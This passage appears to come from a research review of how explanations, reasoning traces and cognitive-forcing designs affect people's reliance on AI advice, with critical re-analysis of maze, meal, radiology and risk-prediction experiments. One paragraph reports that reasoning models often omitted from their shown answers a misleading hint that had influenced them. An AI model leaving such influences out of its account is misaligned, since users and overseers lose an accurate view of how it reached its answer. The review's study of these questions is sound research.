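The trace and the two-sided explanation have almost the same d′ but differ in c. The trace made people readier to accept an answer than they were with the answer alone, while the two-sided explanation left their readiness about the same. These figures come from each group's pooled judgments, so they describe the group rather than a typical person in it.

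Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the same two measures to older kinds of AI advice, including the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues. They compared 16 conditions with some form of explanation to plain advice, expecting that explanations might raise d′ and make people more willing to accept advice. They found no clear overall pattern in either measure.

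### Did only the two-sided explanation help?

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, and they describe traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". This is hard to reconcile with the d′ scores. If the two-sided explanation's 0.54 counts as an improvement over 0.19 for the answer alone, so does the 0.58 for traces. The one-sided explanation's 0.46 is also closer to 0.54 than to 0.19.

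Both the summary and the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, though the summary had a smaller effect. Palod and colleagues argue that only the two-sided explanation did both. But in the acceptance rates they publish directly, which differ slightly from the derived ones, people accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones with the summary, against 60.4% and 54.2% with the answer alone.

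The significance tests don't support the claim either. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other conditions with the two-sided explanation, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Accuracy was significantly higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and people were significantly more likely to accept wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). The trace and the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.93), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07). None of these tests compares the trace with the answer alone, so they can't show whether the trace was informative.

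Even the advantage of the two-sided explanation over the answer alone is uncertain. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the two-sided explanation (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 17.0). That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each person's eight judgments as independent.

The main problem is that the groups were small. In each group, 25 people judged four right and four wrong answers each, for a total of about 100 judgments of each kind. On wrong answers, the trace and the two-sided explanation differed by only about eight judgments. Each d′ in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.36, so the difference between 0.19 and 0.58 could be chance. The difference in readiness to accept between the trace and the two-sided explanation could also be chance. The experiment can't rule out that two-sided explanations are better, but it gives little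 reason to believe that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones more than traces do.

The study was meant to capture people who have no means of checking, so the results for people who said they couldn't solve a problem are especially relevant. They were right 58.9% of the time with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. People who thought they might solve the problem given more time did slightly better with the two-sided explanation (64.0%) than with the trace (61.7%). People who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. The arguments against the answer may have made them doubt what they knew, though these subgroups are even smaller than the full groups.

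The arguments against an answer did not always identify a real weakness. In the example Palod and colleagues give, the AI solves an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the solution contains any of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

The tie in accuracy also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right on 90% of the problems, they would score about 73% with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

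After each judgment, people who had seen an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces, even though only the traces were generated while R1 worked on the problem. When people called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right in 55.8% of their judgments. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right in 66.7%. Feeling that a trace had helped was therefore, if anything, associated with lower accuracy. But the question came after the judgment, so some people may have called a trace unhelpful just because they had already rejected its answer.

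### What readers can find in a trace

A reasoning trace can help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones only if the text differs noticeably between them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the text often differs very little, even though the model's internal activity contains a strong signal of error. The models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. A classifier that used only the surface of the text scored 0.59 at separating correct traces from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.95.

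People who read R1's traces had a d′ of 0.58, which corresponds to about 0.66 on this scale if the assumptions of signal detection theory hold. The comparison is rough because the models and problems were different, but in both cases the text gave only a weak indication of whether the answer was right.

The explanation shown to users may also leave out things that affected the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

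People do much better when the steps are short and they can check each one. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people recruited in university classes short GPT-5 solutions, averaging about four steps, to problems involving arithmetic, logic or facts from a supplied text. They put a single error into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

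The study compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution set out a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions. When the solution split the problem into smaller questions, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8%. More participants named the planned format as their favourite (26%) than the plain steps (22%).

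Each participant judged only one solution in each format, so the differences in false alarms amount to a handful of judgments. Lim and colleagues could also put errors into the fact-based problems in only two of the six formats, so the errors were not fully matched. Still, finding the exact faulty step 95.5% of the time is far better than any result people achieved on the entrance-exam problems. Most adults can check for a wrong sum in a four-step solution themselves. R1's trace for the integral runs to more than a dozen paragraphs of calculus, and a participant who had only finished high school would have had trouble checking any of them.

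## Why explanations persuade, and when they help people catch errors

Explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but sometimes they help people catch it, as the heatmaps in the Siemens factory did. Researchers have proposed three accounts of the difference. According to the competence-signal account, people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't check the explanation's content. According to the cost-benefit account, people check when the likely gain seems worth the effort. According to the verification account, an explanation helps only if it makes it easier to tell whether the answer is right.

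### An explanation as a sign of competence

People can respond to a reason without weighing it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of this. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people agreed more often to a request to use a photocopier when it came with a reason, even the empty one "because I have to make copies". Malin Eiband and colleagues found that meaningless explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

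Even a meaningless explanation can make people accept more of an AI's advice. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw only the AI's advice, some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that advice, and some saw words highlighted at random. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* recounts that people accepted the advice more often with random highlights than with none.

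*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) estimates that even random highlights raised accuracy by 7 percentage points over advice alone (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for real highlights (7 to 13). The AI was accurate enough that agreeing with it more raised people's scores, so most of the benefit of the real highlights seems to have had little to do with which words they marked.

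Long written explanations may work similarly. According to *Adjust for Trust*, people tend to believe a plausible one without closely checking its accuracy or logic. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

But people don't ignore content altogether. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In the study by Park and colleagues, most people who read faulty reasoning chains noticed the contradictions and made-up details. The competence-signal account alone doesn't explain when people look at the content.

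### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that following wrong advice is partly a strategic choice. Someone who receives advice can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. People weigh the benefits of each option against its drawbacks, mainly time and mental effort, and pick the one that seems better overall, often without being aware of doing so. The benefits include money, professional pride and avoiding a serious mistake.

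A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and a person who checks its answer will be right with probability q. If a right answer is worth v and checking costs k in effort, then checking is worthwhile when

(q − p) × v > k

If the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the true answer, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per question when a right answer earns 50 cents. When a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

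The variable k is the effort required by the easiest way to check. Without an explanation, the easiest way is usually to solve the problem. An explanation lowers k only if following it is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that this is why explanations failed in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The reviews were so easy to judge that an explanation saved little effort, and the explanations for the law questions were hard to follow.

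The formula also implies that people will check less as the AI gets better, because q − p shrinks. This can be sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the advice, but an experimenter would record overreliance whenever that advice was wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, given what the person could know at the time.

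### Five experiments with mazes

To test the model, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, which let them vary the effort of solving and the effort of checking separately. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, it also showed its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

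The five studies had 731 participants in total, all American crowd workers. In most of the studies, participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. In the main part they got no feedback.

The first study used mazes of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) and 50 by 50 (hard). Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the other half also saw the path drawn on the maze. In the second study, another 170 people saw the path as a list of written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". The list contains the same information as the drawn path, but the reader has to trace it square by square.

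The fourth study tested the benefit side of the model by varying the pay for correct answers. Each of 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance, apparently in log-odds, the usual scale for models of yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, if someone follows half of the wrong suggestions, a fall of 0.93 would reduce that to about 28%, and a fall of 1.74 would reduce it to about 15%.

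| Change | Fall in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a drawn path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a drawn path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
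| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per right answer, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A drawn path clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and it did so again in the fourth study, by 2.47. It also made people more accurate in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but that result was inconclusive.

They conclude that explanations help more when the task is harder. The estimates do rise with difficulty, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effect could be similar in all three maze sizes. The easy mazes also had much less overreliance to remove, because people could see the right exit for themselves. The result for hard mazes is therefore more certain than the comparison between sizes.

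The third study tested how far overreliance could fall. Another 31 people solved hard mazes with a drawn path that made mistakes more obvious. For 16 of them the path stopped at the wall it would have crossed, and for the other 15 it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the second group followed a wrong suggestion. This result is based on only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people don't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

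In the last study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation (the path) as well, for 50. The offer for the second option fell each time they chose it and rose each time they turned it down, so after five choices it showed roughly how much pay they would give up to have the path. They gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. So people valued explanations most where the model predicts that explanations save the most effort.

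People who saw written directions followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation, which doesn't fit the competence-signal account. If the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, they should have followed wrong suggestions more often. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had designed the experiments to keep trust from affecting the results. They avoided giving the AI human qualities, called its answers "suggestions", and let people see it make mistakes during practice. With an interface built to look confident and helpful, explanations might lead people to follow more wrong suggestions.

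### Explanations that verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

If an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit and draws one, a person can check the answer by tracing the path. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. Finding such a path may take a long search, but checking it takes only as long as tracing it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which no fast general method of finding a solution is known, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

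An AI might label a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects and theme, even though the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A person can't tell from the highlights whether the review is positive overall, even if they show exactly what drove the AI's answer. The person has to read the whole review, which is the original task.

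A highlight can be enough to confirm an answer, so highlighting itself doesn't explain the difference. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, for example, the AI could highlight a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm. The links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may also have helped because people could open them and look for the relevant fact.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help people if they can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but always gives an explanation that shows whether its answer is right. A person who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the AI's correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. By the same calculation, a person who is right 50% of the time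 alone would reach 55%.

Many explanations that can't confirm an answer might still expose a mistake. For example, a doctor would be right to worry if an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps much. First, an AI is often wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review. Second, it can be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects the explanation may throw away a right answer. Whether or not the AI was right, that person then has to solve the problem unaided. Even a perfect explanation can't verify a prediction when the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

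To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 experimental comparisons from published studies:

| | Complementary performance | Advice and confidence alone did it too | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of their decisions are debatable. They count written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts as unverifiable in one study, which found no complementary performance, but count interactive arguments about similar questions as verifiable in another, which did find it. The maze study is also one of the five successes, so it can't independently support both the cost-benefit account and this one.

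### Partial and full solutions

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave 264 people shortest-path problems and 210 people text-correction tasks. The AI's advice came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The partial explanation was a kind of cognitive forcing because it left some of the reasoning for the person to complete.

According to the summary of results in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers with a partial solution than with no explanation, and less still with the complete solution. This doesn't match the competence-signal account, which predicts that people accept wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation, and probably most often with a full one. It also doesn't match the idea that the main problem is people not thinking enough, which predicts that partial explanations work best.

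This fits the verification account, because people can check both kinds of answer. Someone who sees the whole proposed route can add up its length and look for a shorter one, and someone who sees a proposed correction can read the sentence with it in place. A partial solution leaves people more of that work to do. The cost-benefit account predicts the same result, since a full solution takes less effort to check.

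Fok and Weld had conjectured that drawing 90% of a path through a maze might still save people enough effort to help, which is consistent with the benefit from partial solutions. They also considered a maze with three exits, where the task is to find which exit has the shortest path. They predicted that drawing a path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't produce complementary performance, because a person would still need to know the shortest paths to the other two.

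The benefit of full solutions on shortest-path problems doesn't necessarily contradict the second conjecture, because the two claims concern different outcomes. People may reject more wrong advice without doing better than both the AI and an unaided person. They can also partly check the advice when shown a single route. They can't tell from that route alone that no shorter one exists, but if they spot a shorter one, they know the advice is wrong.

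Discussing the experiments later in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) adds that people's response to the forcing depended on how difficult the task was. They engaged with it when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Partial explanations may therefore help least on the problems where people most need help.

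### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Most of these explanations are computed from the case and the AI's advice, so they contain no new evidence about the true answer, which limits what they can do. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes this point in a footnote, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove it mathematically.

Let x be the case, a the advice, e the explanation and s the true answer. In the income task described earlier, x is a person's profile, a is "over $50,000" and e is the row of bars. The explanation is the output of some fixed procedure applied to the case and the advice:

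e = E(x, a)

Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how cases, advice and true answers are related and makes no mistakes in using that knowledge. Once this reasoner has seen x and a, only one value of e is possible. Seeing it rules nothing out, so

P(s | x, a, e) = P(s | x, a)

The explanation doesn't change the ideal reasoner's beliefs, best decision or expected score. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a piece of information can't make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues call the explanation a "garbling" of the case and the advice, meaning it carries at most the same information, and usually less.

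For the same reason, the AI's advice is also redundant if the reasoner can see everything the AI used. For example, an ideal radiologist who could see the whole X-ray would not need the AI's diagnosis or its heatmap.

Real people need explanations because they can't extract everything a case contains. Any benefit from this kind of explanation must therefore come from making up for some limitation. Guo and colleagues describe two such limitations. A person may perceive the case imperfectly, like a radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to use. Or a person may form the right beliefs but not consistently choose the best action.

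The proof doesn't cover explanations that add evidence from outside the question. A link to a document, for example, could give even a very good reasoner new information.

The argument also leads to a test that researchers can run before an experiment. They ask people to make the decisions without an explanation, then calculate how much an ideal reasoner who knew those decisions would gain from the explanation. Guo and colleagues applied this test to the reviews in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The explanations added almost no information beyond people's own decisions, except when they explained the top answer on the book reviews. Guo and colleagues say the test would have predicted the disappointing results.

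They also reject the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. An explanation that reveals little about the answer can still help people use what they know better, for example by warning them that the AI is unreliable and that they should trust their own judgment. A heatmap could likewise draw attention to part of an image without proving anything about it. This is a sound objection to the idea that explanations can help only through verification. It is less effective against the weaker claim that explanations rarely produce complementary performance without verification, because that claim is about what happens in practice.

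### Evidence that separates the accounts

The cost-benefit and verification accounts overlap a good deal, because an answer that is easier to verify takes less effort to check. Fok and Weld cite the maze experiments in arguing that an explanation can be useful without offering complete proof, as long as it saves enough effort. Under both accounts, a drawn path should help in a hard maze, and full solutions should beat partial ones on tasks that people can check.

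The effect of pay is the best evidence that people's willingness to check an answer matters, as well as how easily they can check it. When the reward rose from one cent to 50 cents, people followed fewer wrong suggestions, although the mazes and paths were no easier to check. The written directions also support this, because they contained everything needed to verify the answer but were tedious to follow and did not reduce overreliance.

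The fake hotel reviews show that low effort isn't enough either, even when the task is hard. Highlighted words take almost no effort to read, and people found the task hard, but real highlights helped only about three percentage points more than random ones, a difference that could be chance. If low effort and a hard task were enough, the difference should have been much larger. Neither kind of highlight let people check whether a review was fake.

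The competence-signal account is also strongest for those reviews, since neither of the other accounts explains why random highlights would raise acceptance. It may describe what people do when checking the advice would take too much effort. They still have to decide whether to trust it, and even an empty explanation may persuade them to. But if this account were complete, the written directions should have raised overreliance in the hard mazes, and they didn't. Practice with feedback might explain the difference, because people had already seen that the AI could be wrong.

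None of these experiments varied pay, effort and verifiability together, and the mazes made verification unusually reliable. A path crossed a wall whenever it led to a wrong exit, and only then, so anyone who looked carefully could be certain whether the exit was right. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no such visible error, and a reader who works through it may end up more convinced.

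## Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing makes advice harder to accept without thinking, rather than easier to check. In several experiments, it made people less likely to follow wrong advice. It rarely made them much more accurate overall, partly because they sometimes also became less likely to follow correct advice.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, where doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but a bias misleads them or they combine the evidence badly. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Pat Croskerry in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* for a distinction between two kinds of remedy. Educational strategies teach doctors about common errors in advance, for example through courses or simulations. Forcing functions act while doctors are deciding, for example by making them rule out an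 alternative before going on.

Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than training did. Training helps only if doctors remember it at the right moment, whereas a forcing function reminds them.

Two of the three designs adapted to AI advice were also meant to do something besides prompt thought. Answering before seeing the advice should protect people from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Letting people ask for the advice may avoid the resistance they sometimes feel when unrequested advice contradicts them.

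### An experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested these designs on 199 American crowd workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to replace about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

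The simulated AI found the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave its top four replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. A participant could notice this by comparing the list with the photograph. If the AI had missed the rice, for example, the list wouldn't include it.

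One condition had no AI. Two used simple explanation designs, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation, but participants had to click a button to see it, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of each 12.

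| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Right swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

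When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 8% with simple explanations. Forcing also reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. Both differences were statistically significant. But people working without AI found the right ingredient for 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

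Overreliance on the AI for the whole swap fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant. This measure counted participants as overrelying only if they chose both the ingredient the AI suggested removing and its suggested replacement, and many who removed the wrong ingredient picked a different replacement.

Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with cognitive forcing and with simple explanations. Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often than wrong. The averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with simple explanations, and this loss nearly cancelled the gain. Both groups did worse than the AI alone.

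The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, though a larger experiment might have found a difference. The results therefore support forcing designs as a group rather than answering first in particular. The designs may also work in different ways. For instance, people who never click the button to see the advice can't follow it, so overreliance may have fallen partly because some people never saw the wrong advice.

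None of the designs asked people why the AI might be wrong, although later papers sometimes describe the experiment that way, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) do when they introduce their own forcing questions.

### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that forcing might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard. They measured Need for Cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median score. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong:

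| | High, simple explanation | High, forcing | Low, simple explanation | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to replace | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Right swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Forcing helped people with both high and low Need for Cognition find the right ingredient. Only the high group also got significantly more whole swaps right and followed the AI's wrong ingredient significantly less often. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited the high group more and could widen the existing gap between the two groups. Across all the meals with AI help, the high group found the right ingredient 67% of the time and the low group 44%.

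However, the evidence for an unequal benefit is weak. The researchers analysed each half separately and did not test whether the effect of forcing differed between them. One group can easily show a significant result and the other a non-significant one even when the true effects are the same. The share of right ingredients rose by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The gains in whole swaps differed more, at 9 points and 3, but the reported margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

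The overreliance figures could also be misleading. People with a low Need for Cognition followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions under both kinds of design, but they caught no more of its errors, because they more often chose a wrong ingredient of their own instead.

### Answering first when predicting risk

An earlier experiment did test answering first on its own. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 crowd workers to estimate how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. They asked another 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

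Green and Chen scored each estimate with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is:

score = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the estimate, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays the loan and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants earned more for higher scores, and they score highest on average by reporting what they really believe.

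| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer-first design, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer-first design, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both settings when they answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With defendants, answering first closed 60% of the gap between unaided people's scores and the algorithm's, compared with 46% when people saw the estimate immediately. With loans, it closed 82%, compared with 68%. These advantages were statistically significant but very small compared with the variation between individual estimates, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations.

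More than two-thirds of the improvement over unaided people was already present in participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's estimate for that case. Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned from seeing the algorithm's estimates on earlier cases.

Participants did not learn when to rely on the algorithm, though. In the answer-first design, how much the algorithm influenced their estimates was not significantly related to how good its estimate was. Across designs, scores tended to be higher where people matched the algorithm's estimate more often. The benefit of answering first may therefore have had little to do with catching the algorithm's errors, which is the usual reason for using this design.

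Green and Chen also tried other changes to the interface. Scores did not rise significantly when people saw which facts had pushed the algorithm's estimate up or down, or when the form was pre-filled with that estimate. Telling people the outcome after each case lowered their scores. Many began to treat the task as a yes-or-no guess and chose more extreme probabilities.

Answering before seeing the algorithm's estimate reduced a racial disparity. Under every design, people tended to go above the estimate for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. The average gap was 2.3 percentage points when they saw the estimate immediately and 0.6 points when they answered first.

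### Radiologists who rarely change their minds

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how professionals are affected by seeing AI advice before or after making their own initial judgement. An earlier crowdsourced experiment, also led by Riccardo Fogliato, had found no difference in performance between the two orders, but experts may have settled habits that crowd workers lack.

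Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, equivalent to about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flags from the start.

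Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold helps to isolate the effect of the flags, because the AI was almost equally confident about both. Radiologists who saw the advice at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a gap of 28 points. For radiologists who answered first, the gap was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. They revised too few answers for the flags to explain much of this gap, which probably reflects differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gaps is therefore a better guide to the flags' influence than the full 28 points.

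The flags had much less influence on findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists marked 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the flags at once and 65% when they answered first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

Radiologists were 91% accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice at once and 90% accurate when they answered first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the right answer is clearest. On these, radiologists who saw the advice at once followed 96% of right advice and 38% of wrong advice, compared with 94% and 34% for those who answered first.

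These figures give a d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, of about 2.1 when the radiologists saw the AI's advice immediately and 2.0 when they answered first. Answering first seems to have made them more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* provides a formula that helps explain why such a change may do little for accuracy:

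R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B)

B is people's actual score. R is the score of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's in each case. Rₘ is the best score this reasoner could get if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as people did when the two answers differed. R − Rₘ is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and Rₘ − B is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. A design that only makes people warier can help if they were following the AI too often, but it won't help them choose the right cases. The veterinary AI was more accurate than either group of radiologists, so they had little to gain from being warier in general.

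Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. People may also want to defend an answer they have already given. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who answer first may anchor on their own judgment instead of the AI's.

Seeing the advice immediately may even have led the radiologists to take disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. This difference is very uncertain because there were only 19 radiologists, some of whom never asked for a second opinion.

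### Forcing under time pressure

Being in a hurry gives people more reason to accept advice without checking it and to resent an extra step. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which crowd workers prescribed medicines to sick aliens.

Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating it. One medicine was best, another worked less well, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, which people could check against the rules. Accepting any recommendation other than the best medicine counted as overreliance.

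In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with countdown clocks on the screen or without them. The accuracy figures give half credit for the weaker medicine:

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, advice at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Clock, advice at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

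Answering before seeing the advice made no significant difference to any of the three measures when there was no clock. With a clock, people who answered first overrelied significantly less but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their accuracy was about the same. Swaroop and colleagues therefore consider showing the advice immediately the better compromise when time is short. However, part of the delay came from the set-up, because the clock recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and people who answered first got another 20 seconds to revise.

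Cognitive forcing may have had little effect without time pressure because the puzzles were unfamiliar and already required deliberate thought. Time pressure raised overreliance on advice shown immediately from 41% to 59%, so there was more overreliance for forcing to reduce.

Time pressure can also have lasting effects. In a first experiment with 159 people, the researchers switched a time limit on and off every five minutes. People kept working quickly after the limit was removed, so the second experiment used separate groups.

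Swaroop and colleagues found no significant relationship between overreliance and Need for Cognition. They suggest that the game-like puzzles may have motivated everyone to think, and that a few survey questions measure personality only roughly. People's earlier behaviour predicted overreliance better, as those who overrelied most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half.

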